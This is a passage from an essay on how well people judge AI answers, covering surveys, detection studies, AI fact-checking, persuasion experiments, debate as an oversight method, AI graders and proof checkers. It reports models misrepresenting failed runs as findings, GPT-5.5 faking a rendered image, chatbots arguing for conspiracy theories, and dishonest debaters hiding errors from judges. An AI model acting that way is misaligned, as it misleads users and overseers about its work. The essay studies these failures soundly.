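Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in 2025. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and heavier users reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. The link was strongest for reflection, where a difference of one standard deviation in use went with a drop of about two thirds of a standard deviation (a standardised coefficient of −0.66). The coefficient was −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand. The paper has some statistical errors. It gives the confidence interval for the −0.21 coefficient as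 0.09 to 0.34, which may just be a missing minus sign, but another interval does not contain the estimate it was calculated for.

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) is the weakest of the three. It reports that people who use AI more score lower on critical thinking, based on 666 volunteers in the United Kingdom whom Gerlich recruited through social media. Almost half of them had doctorates, so the sample was not typical of the country. The paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. A third table, which is supposed to show how critical thinking varies with AI use, has no row for AI use. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a duplicated table but did not fix these problems.

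Gerlich also argues that AI use lowers critical thinking by increasing cognitive offloading. But in one table the correlation between AI use and offloading is 0.89, which suggests that the two sets of questions measured nearly the same thing. One was about how much people rely on AI for information and decisions, and the other was about how much they use digital devices for memory and problem solving. If so, the correlation is little evidence that AI use increases offloading.

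All three surveys rely heavily on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and people who accept wrong answers often don't know it. Shaw and Nave's participants were no less confident when the chatbot had misled them more often. If asked, many might sincerely have said that they evaluate AI's answers carefully. Self-reports can also make heavy AI use and little reflection look linked when they aren't, because frank students may admit to both while students who want to make a good impression deny both. Choudhuri and colleagues found no sign of such distortion using standard statistical checks, but these checks can miss it.

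A correlation also can't show that AI use came first. Suppose 100 students like to think things through and 100 don't, and that 30 of the first group and 70 of the second use AI every day. Even if AI has no effect on anyone, 70% of the daily users will be students who don't like to think things through, compared with 30% of the other students. Age could produce a similar pattern in Gerlich's data. The youngest participants used AI most and had the lowest scores, but they might have scored lower than older participants before chatbots existed.

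There is some evidence that people who dislike mental effort turn to AI more. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored lower on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking than those who consulted it once or never. A few minutes with seven puzzles can hardly have changed how much they enjoy thinking, but years of using AI before the experiment might have. Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a cycle in which students who hand over their thinking to AI get worse at thinking and then need AI more. They say their survey shows only associations, and they would have to follow the same students for several years to find out whether the cycle exists.

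## What people learn about AI by using it

Years of heavy use could also make people harder to fool. Someone who asks a chatbot for help every day will sometimes get a program that crashes, a recipe that makes too little food, or the title of a book that doesn't exist. After enough of these mistakes, they may learn that the chatbot invents references but rarely makes punctuation errors, and check its references more carefully. Shaw and Nave's participants had only seven questions to become familiar with an unusually bad chatbot. Regular users have had far more practice, while people who have never used a chatbot can rely only on advertisements and headlines.

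Users do notice failures. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study* describes interviews with more than 80,000 users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Their biggest concern was that AI is unreliable. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* explains that the company invited its users to talk to an AI interviewer. The participants were therefore volunteers, and those who had been let down may have had more to say. Still, knowing that chatbots make mistakes is much less useful than knowing which answers are wrong.

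### When mistakes teach people something

People can learn to judge AI from experience only if they find out soon, and with little doubt, which answers were wrong, and if the errors follow a pattern that lasts long enough to be worth learning. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they got immediate feedback and were paid.

Programming often meets these conditions, because a programmer can run the code and see it crash. But code that runs can contain a security hole that nobody discovers for a year. Summaries meet the conditions less often. People usually ask for a summary because they don't have time to read the document, so they rarely find out what it left out. Someone who gets a wrong answer about history or law may repeat it for years without anyone correcting them.

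Uneven feedback can even mislead users about where an AI is reliable. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 cooking questions and 100 history questions and gets 10 of each wrong. A user discovers eight of the cooking mistakes when the food turns out badly, but only one of the history mistakes. The chatbot now seems far more reliable on history, so the user checks its history answers less, even though mistakes there are likely to go unnoticed.

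People can also overreact to the errors they see. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than the human alternative. This reaction lowers people's overall trust in the algorithm without making them better at judging when to rely on it.

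### Recognising AI-written text

The best evidence that using AI teaches people something about it comes from a different skill, recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid nine freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half using the same headlines.

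Four of the freelancers never used AI or used it only for things other than writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Some had plausible but mistaken theories, for instance that any unusual word was a sign of AI.

The other five often used AI for writing or editing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mistook only 3% of the human ones for AI. They then judged another 240 articles, including some that the researchers had disguised by having a model paraphrase them or make them sound more human. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Individually they were less accurate, catching 87% of the AI articles on average and misjudging about 6% of the human ones.

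Although Russell and colleagues never told the freelancers which articles they had got wrong, the frequent users had been getting a kind of feedback at work. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a paragraph knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so every request gives them another correctly labelled example of AI prose. False statements don't come with a label, so people could become excellent at recognising AI's style while learning very little about its errors.

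AI use may not fully explain the difference between the two groups. The researchers began with five people, one of whom was almost perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is fairly impressive, but people who write and edit a lot may notice word choice more than others do, whether or not they use AI.

Some of the five did worse when the model changed. One relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. When the articles came from Claude, this person's detection rate fell from 97% to 80%, and they wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles, up from none. Another, who took informality as a sign of a human author, caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the o1-Pro articles that the researchers had disguised. The majority vote stayed accurate because the others were looking for different signs. A person working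 alone would not have known that their method had stopped working.

Recognising AI text is a useful indirect check because it gives a reader some idea of where an article came from, but the reader still has to work out whether the article is true.

### Does familiarity remove the magic?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who understand AI less tend to be more willing to use it. We would expect roughly the opposite if using AI made it seem less magical, because the people who used it most would then understand it better than others do. In one of the paper's seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question quiz about AI and then said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Those who did worse on the quiz were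 more willing to use it, but the link was weak, with quiz scores accounting for only about 5% of the variation in willingness.

In other studies, people who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical and feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for some of their enthusiasm. Yet they rated AI as less capable than other people did, and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks that need only logic or calculation. That could reflect good judgement about where AI works, but Tully and colleagues asked about preferences and did not test how well the AI would have done.

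In a study more directly about experience, Tully and colleagues asked 401 online workers how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months, then gave them a quiz. The researchers considered this a hard test of their theory, since using AI could teach people about it. The heavier users still scored lower.

When Inouzhe Valdes analyzed the five kinds of tool separately, most of that link came from image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools, which most participants had never tried. The main analysis found no significant link for writing assistants such as ChatGPT. In a second analysis, which adjusted for a different set of characteristics, heavier users of these assistants again knew less about AI.

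This is only weak evidence that chatbot use teaches people nothing. People who know little may take up AI most eagerly and then learn from it, and these two effects would cancel out in a survey taken at a single point in time. The quiz also covered general knowledge about AI, but a user may know that a chatbot is bad at crosswords without being able to explain why.

### What AI can do now and what it will do later

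Users learn about the model they use, but voters and officials also have to judge where the technology is going. In August 2026, Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The two groups disagreed much less about the present. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff had similar views of what AI could already do at the level of a skilled professional. This could mean that ordinary people have learned what AI can do, whether by using it or by hearing about it from others, but both groups could also be wrong. The researchers also left out the 12% to 21% of the public (depending on the question) who answered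 "don't know", so the agreement is only among people who had an opinion.

Sacher and colleagues think the gap in expectations comes partly from different experiences of AI. 26% of US adults who use AI at work said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff work with AI every day, which may give them a better view of how fast it is improving. But they also work for a company that benefits if people expect rapid progress, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job there. Ordinary use does not seem to produce the same expectations. The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic survey of Claude users, beginners and experienced users expected much the same pace of progress.

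### How often users question answers

Researchers can use records of real conversations, rather than people's own accounts, to measure how often people check AI answers. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. One of its own models classified each conversation by whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

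In 86% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the rest. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat the first answer as a starting point.

That may be good advice, but the figure is weak support for it, because longer conversations give people more chances to question something. A person who questions one reply in 50, and is equally careful in every conversation, will question at least one reply in about 4% of conversations with two replies and 18% of those with ten. The 86% is also too high for chatbot use in general, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which left out people who asked only one question.

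About 12% of the conversations produced an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these, users gave Claude more detailed instructions but examined the result less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but also that they may have checked it outside the conversation, for example by running the code.

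Anthropic sells Claude and helped to develop the list of 11 behaviours, and its advice to have longer conversations would increase use of its product. The result about finished work is less convenient for the company and therefore somewhat more credible. Anthropic has not yet compared new users with experienced ones on these behaviours, which would show whether people learn to check. Anthropic (2026) did find, in its March Economic Index report, that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to ask better questions, or people who got bad responses may have stopped using Claude. Neither explanation implies that experienced users are better at noticing when a response is wrong.

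Citations can mislead people, as a polished look can. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an AI model's advice. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one. The gap between accepting good and bad advice therefore shrank from 26 percentage points to 12. These figures are imprecise because the physicians were rarely right when the AI was wrong, and the answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, physicians learn during their careers to put more trust in claims with sources, and this habit seems to have misled them here, though it serves them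 well with journal articles.

Students may be more sceptical. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT while they worked on quizzes. In 46 attempts (15%), students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong. They followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in only 13 (4%). The researchers concluded that students had thought critically and not relied too much on AI. But whether this conclusion holds depends on how often ChatGPT was correct. If it was correct in 270 attempts and incorrect in 45, for instance, students would have got questions wrong by ignoring 17% of its correct suggestions and by following 29% of its incorrect ones.

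*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 US poll in which 39% of people who use chatbots said they think they are growing too dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This fits Choudhuri's finding that heavier users report less reflection. Fewer people would probably feel this way if experience were making most users more watchful, although a person can feel dependent on a tool and still check it.

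### Courses and warnings

If people learn poorly from experience alone, schools could supply the feedback that everyday use lacks. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised judging and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who had not.

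Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for other pupils. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts, 74% compared with 79%. They seem to have become more selective, but the difference in selectivity between the groups could be due to chance, so the workshop may just have made pupils warier of suggestions in general.

Other results are more encouraging. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. The workshop pupils' verdicts on its answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as better judgement, but they don't make clear whether they counted how often pupils called an answer correct or how often their verdicts were accurate. Only the first measure would clearly show that pupils had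 got better at telling good answers from bad.

The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable. The researchers left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and if those pupils were less keen on school, the workshop group would look better than it should. Two days is also a short time, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources. Clerc and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which a short AI literacy course did not reduce overreliance.

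Warnings cost less than workshops, and most chatbots already display one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read more detailed information about the risks of asking chatbots about health. Overall, they trusted the chatbots less afterwards but were no more confident about when to rely on them. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, though this doesn't mean they became better at judging when to rely on it. Those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. The researchers think such warnings can correct excessive trust, which may well be true for people who believe everything a chatbot tells them.

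Questionnaires about AI literacy have a similar weakness. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the part of a language model scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group. The difference was clear for understanding data and programming AI, but for detecting AI it could have been chance. In the French study, pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and thinking habits did not reliably predict how they behaved with the chatbot. Fernandes also found that people who claim to know more about AI overestimate their results by more. Together, these findings are a good reason to test what people do with AI answers instead of asking them how well they understand AI.

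PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, may eventually provide such data on a large scale. The OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, plans to add a test of media and AI literacy in 2029. Its education director, Andreas Schleicher, wants schools to teach pupils to interpret and assess what AI produces. He thinks it especially important that they can tell fact from opinion, cope with ambiguity and evaluate information critically. To measure discernment, the test would have to include plenty of correct AI answers and give pupils credit for accepting them.

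## Using search engines, chatbots and proof checkers to test claims

A pupil who has learned to doubt a chatbot still has to find out whether a particular answer is right. Many people check by searching the web for a news story or asking a second chatbot about the first one's reply. If such tools work well, people could judge claims far outside their own knowledge, and losing some skills would matter less.

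### Searching for a false story

People can become more likely to believe a false news story when they search online for other reports of it, as teachers often advise. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the accuracy of recent news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. Of the 3,006 participants, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. If 30 in 100 people would believe a false story without being encouraged to search, about 36 would if encouraged. The researchers repeated the experiment four times with consistent results.

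The effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Suppose a website invents a story that a town has banned gas cookers. Newspapers haven't reported the nonexistent ban, so a search for the town's name and "gas cooker ban" brings up mostly sites that copied the story. A reader can easily mistake these copies for independent sources. In Goldman's terms, the later sites always repeat the first one, so their agreement on the story adds no evidence that it is true.

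Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe low-quality sources whether or not their stories were true. Searching may help more a few weeks later, once fact-checkers have written about the story. Many people who search today read an AI summary first, which could ease or worsen the problem, depending on the pages it draws on.

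### Asking a chatbot about a headline

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed people political headlines, some with a fact-check by ChatGPT. The chatbot correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts did not get significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did help.

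A 90% catch rate means little on its own, because a nurse could catch every error by distrusting every answer. People were less likely to believe a true headline when ChatGPT wrongly labelled it false. They were also more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT said it was unsure, perhaps because they expected a false story to get a clear verdict.

DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT tested is now outdated and that participants saw only one response from it. A current model that can search the web should mislabel far fewer headlines. But a more accurate checker doesn't change people's tendency to follow it when it is wrong, which appeared in this experiment and, with a later model, in Shaw and Nave's.

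Whether people believe a checker also depends on more than its accuracy. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the claims and the replies depended mainly on their own backgrounds, with higher ratings from those who already accepted the scientific consensus or already knew ChatGPT. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes work by Liao and Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong. Verification tools made people more sceptical, though perhaps of right answers as well as wrong ones.

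People who rely on AI to check claims may also lose the skill of checking. Conner-Simons, in *MIT study finds reliance on AI for news verification weakens users' own...*, describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who had used AI to verify news got worse at detecting misinformation once they no longer had it. This is more relevant to judging AI than most results about deskilling, because the ability that declined was a kind of judgement. But detecting a false news story without help is a different task from detecting a chatbot's false verdict, and someone could get worse at the first while getting better at the second.

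### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, and for them

A chatbot can also give reasons, which people can weigh for themselves. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who began 80% sure would typically end about 64% sure. The drop lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they checked as true and the rest as misleading.

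In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the researchers had inconsistently applied the paper's criteria for excluding participants and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The effect nevertheless looks solid. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026, which cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, the drop is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

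The effect also seems to depend at least partly on argument. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested similar conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced confidence in those claims more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people that compared eight versions of the debunking conversation, found that the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

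In all of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for the better-supported side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. People rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

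| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with orders to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, so people who could tell good arguments from bad ones should have moved much further in one direction than the other. With most of the models they did not. People also rated the arguments of the standard GPT-4o as stronger and more informative when it was misleading them. (A pooled analysis later in the paper has the ratings the other way round, which may be a slip.)

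Telling the model to be accurate helped, partly because it then sometimes argued against the theory it was told to promote. But belief still rose a little, and a separate analysis suggests that accurate claims can also persuade people of a conspiracy theory. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points. Someone who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong if a chatbot truthfully says that a bank bought shares in an arms company a week before a war but leaves out that the bank buys such shares every month.

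Some results are more encouraging. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, and belief fell by 14 points among those who talked to a copy instructed to promote the theory. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People were also cautious about supporting a theory publicly. The share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by only about nine after conversations with the chatbot that promoted it most successfully.

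Costello and colleagues also examined whose views changed most. People who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, while frequent users of AI shifted less. Experience could make people harder to fool, but frequent users were also harder to correct, so their resistance is stubbornness as much as judgement. Participants weren't assigned to use AI frequently, so the study can't show that experience caused this resistance.

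Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in experiments with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* reports that training and instructions mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the person, and that persuasion traded off against accuracy. The models are now old, but companies still have an incentive to tune chatbots to win people over, which may make the chatbots worse at checking claims even as users like them more.

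### Two models argue and a person decides

A person who hears only one side from a chatbot depends on whoever instructed it. AI safety researchers have proposed "debate", in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge with less knowledge than either picks a winner.

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a 40-page lease lets them leave after six months. One model says yes and quotes clause 9. Another replies that clause 31 limits clause 9 to commercial tenants. The tenant now has two clauses to read instead of 40 pages. The hope is that lies are harder to keep up than to expose, so debaters do better by being right. Debate can fail if the honest debater's point is too technical for the judge to follow, or if the dishonest one spreads a mistake across an argument so long that nobody can find it. Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's biases.

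In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, to about 70%, while hearing from a single adviser who argued for one answer lowered it by 1.3%.

The most recent experiment showed a similar pattern. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after a discussion, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the basic version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, and participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from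 51.3% to 48.8%.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to the average, and 57.6% is still not much better than guessing. The two groups were about nine points apart after the discussions, a gap that could easily be due to chance with fewer than 100 people in each group.

When Carro and colleagues pooled individual judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Letting people discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

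The researchers also used AI models as judges. Without a debate, and with no mistaken beliefs planted in their instructions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the right statement about 85% of the time. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done much better by asking either model than by reading a debate.

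*Confirmation bias* (2025) found that its aids for human judges did no better than letting people consult a strong model freely. Debate has outperformed a single adviser in experiments where the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but few people would choose such an adviser.

Whether that comparison is unfair depends on what debate is for. If the model is honestly trying to be right, people should ask it directly. Debate is meant for cases where they can't assume this, such as when a company is testing whether its own model is deceiving it. How often such a model would mislead people is unknown, so it is probably too pessimistic to assume an adviser who is wrong half the time, and it is too optimistic to assume one who always tries to help.

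Debate may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of four supervision methods. Debate succeeded most often, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Having one AI check another's work takes little time or money, and it can work well if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model gets ten answers wrong. A checker that catches 80% of errors would leave two. But if six of the ten errors come from a false assumption built into both models, the checker will miss all six and catch about three of the other four, leaving about seven. Adding a third model with the same assumption helps very little. Models can share many errors because they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output.

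Having a model grade its own work creates a further problem, because it applies the same standard it used to produce the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also ranked their own output above better human work. If Epoch had relied on the models' grading, it could have concluded that they were ready to replace its staff.

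Epoch would not have seen this from ordinary benchmarks either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have almost the same score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but when Epoch graded them by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models favoured their own work as much as the others did, and sometimes more.

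Some of the mistakes would be obvious to a person who looked in the right place. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A checker that read only the write-up might have found it convincing, but the missing answers were visible in the raw results.

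The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested AI on freelance jobs. One job required a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model, then produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files as a client would, but its report, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, concludes that human judges are still necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the AI judge has the same limits as the AI workers, and that catching the fake picture means inspecting the 3D model's geometry. This takes patience and the right software, but much less skill than designing a bathroom.

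Using different models as checkers probably helps. In Carro's experiments, panels of three copies of one model became less accurate when they had to agree on an answer, falling from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models improved from 58% to 64% by discussing the question. The researchers had planted false beliefs in some of the judges, so the result doesn't show how much different models disagree without planted beliefs. A company could measure that by adding known errors to the work and recording how many each checker misses and whether they miss the same ones.

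### What a computer-checked proof proves

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Most people would take a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a professor or from an AI that is often wrong.

Proof checkers are programs that test mathematical proofs. Someone writes the theorem in a formal language with exact rules, and the proof is a list of steps in the same language. The checker accepts a step only if a fixed rule derives it from the axioms or earlier steps. The core that applies the rules can be small enough for experts to examine closely, and other people can write a second checker to confirm the result. An AI can then submit a million-line proof that nobody has read, and the checker will reject it if any step fails.

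A proof checker can give more certainty than expert reviewers can. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. The referees spent years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, no cube of a positive whole number is the sum of two such cubes. If the person who writes the formal version leaves out the word "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves it, and the checker will correctly accept the disproof. An AI that searches for anything the checker will accept is likely to find such a gap. The opposite mistake is to include assumptions that contradict each other, which makes any statement provable. So somebody has to read the statement,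 the definitions it relies on and the list of assumptions. This takes a mathematician, though for a famous theorem it is far less work than reading the proof.

Two results from 2026 show how much can depend on a theorem's wording. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, proved that the same thing can happen with no outside force, as Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

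The two results are different theorems, though a newspaper could give them the same headline, and a reader needs to know which one answers their question. Neither proof means that water in a pipe can reach infinite speed, because water consists of molecules and the equations only approximate it. No proof checker can test how closely the equations match real water.

In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted it in November. A program can't check whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by a quantum theory, so people who knew the subject still had to judge that. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee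 also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the race for such results. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

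Understanding also helps mathematicians check definitions. They notice when one is slightly wrong because they know how the objects ought to behave, which they learn largely by working through proofs. If students leave that work to AI, fewer people may be able to spot such errors, which a proof checker doesn't catch. But mathematicians can also learn from a correct proof by studying it and asking an AI to explain it as often as they like. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger.

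Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification. A proof might establish that a program never crashes on files smaller than one gigabyte. It would not cover larger files or establish that the program does what its buyer wanted.

### Forecasts with a score

Forecasts are also easy to check, if people are willing to wait. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

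People can use such scores to compare forecasters without understanding how any of them work. AFP reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

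This is the kind of track record that Goldman favoured, but it applies only to questions that somebody can settle clearly within months. A prediction that AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 won't get a score until then.

Scores are also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and another gives each a 3% chance. The chance that none happens is 61% if the first is right and 22% if the second is right. A year without disasters is therefore only mild evidence for the first forecaster, although a threefold difference in risk would matter a great deal to anyone planning for a disaster.

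### Which questions about AI these checks can reach

| Question about an AI system | Available check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is its theorem true? | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Does its program meet the specification? | Tests, sometimes a proof | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Are its short-range forecasts good? | Scores | Whether the record carries over to other questions |
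| Is its report as good as an expert's? | Experts who grade the work by hand | Whether the experts' standard is the right one |
| Is its summary of a dispute fair? | Debate, or a search for the sources | Much of the original question |
| Will it behave well where nobody has tested it? | None that settles it | Nearly everything |
| Should a court or hospital rely on it? | None | How to weigh the benefits against the harms |

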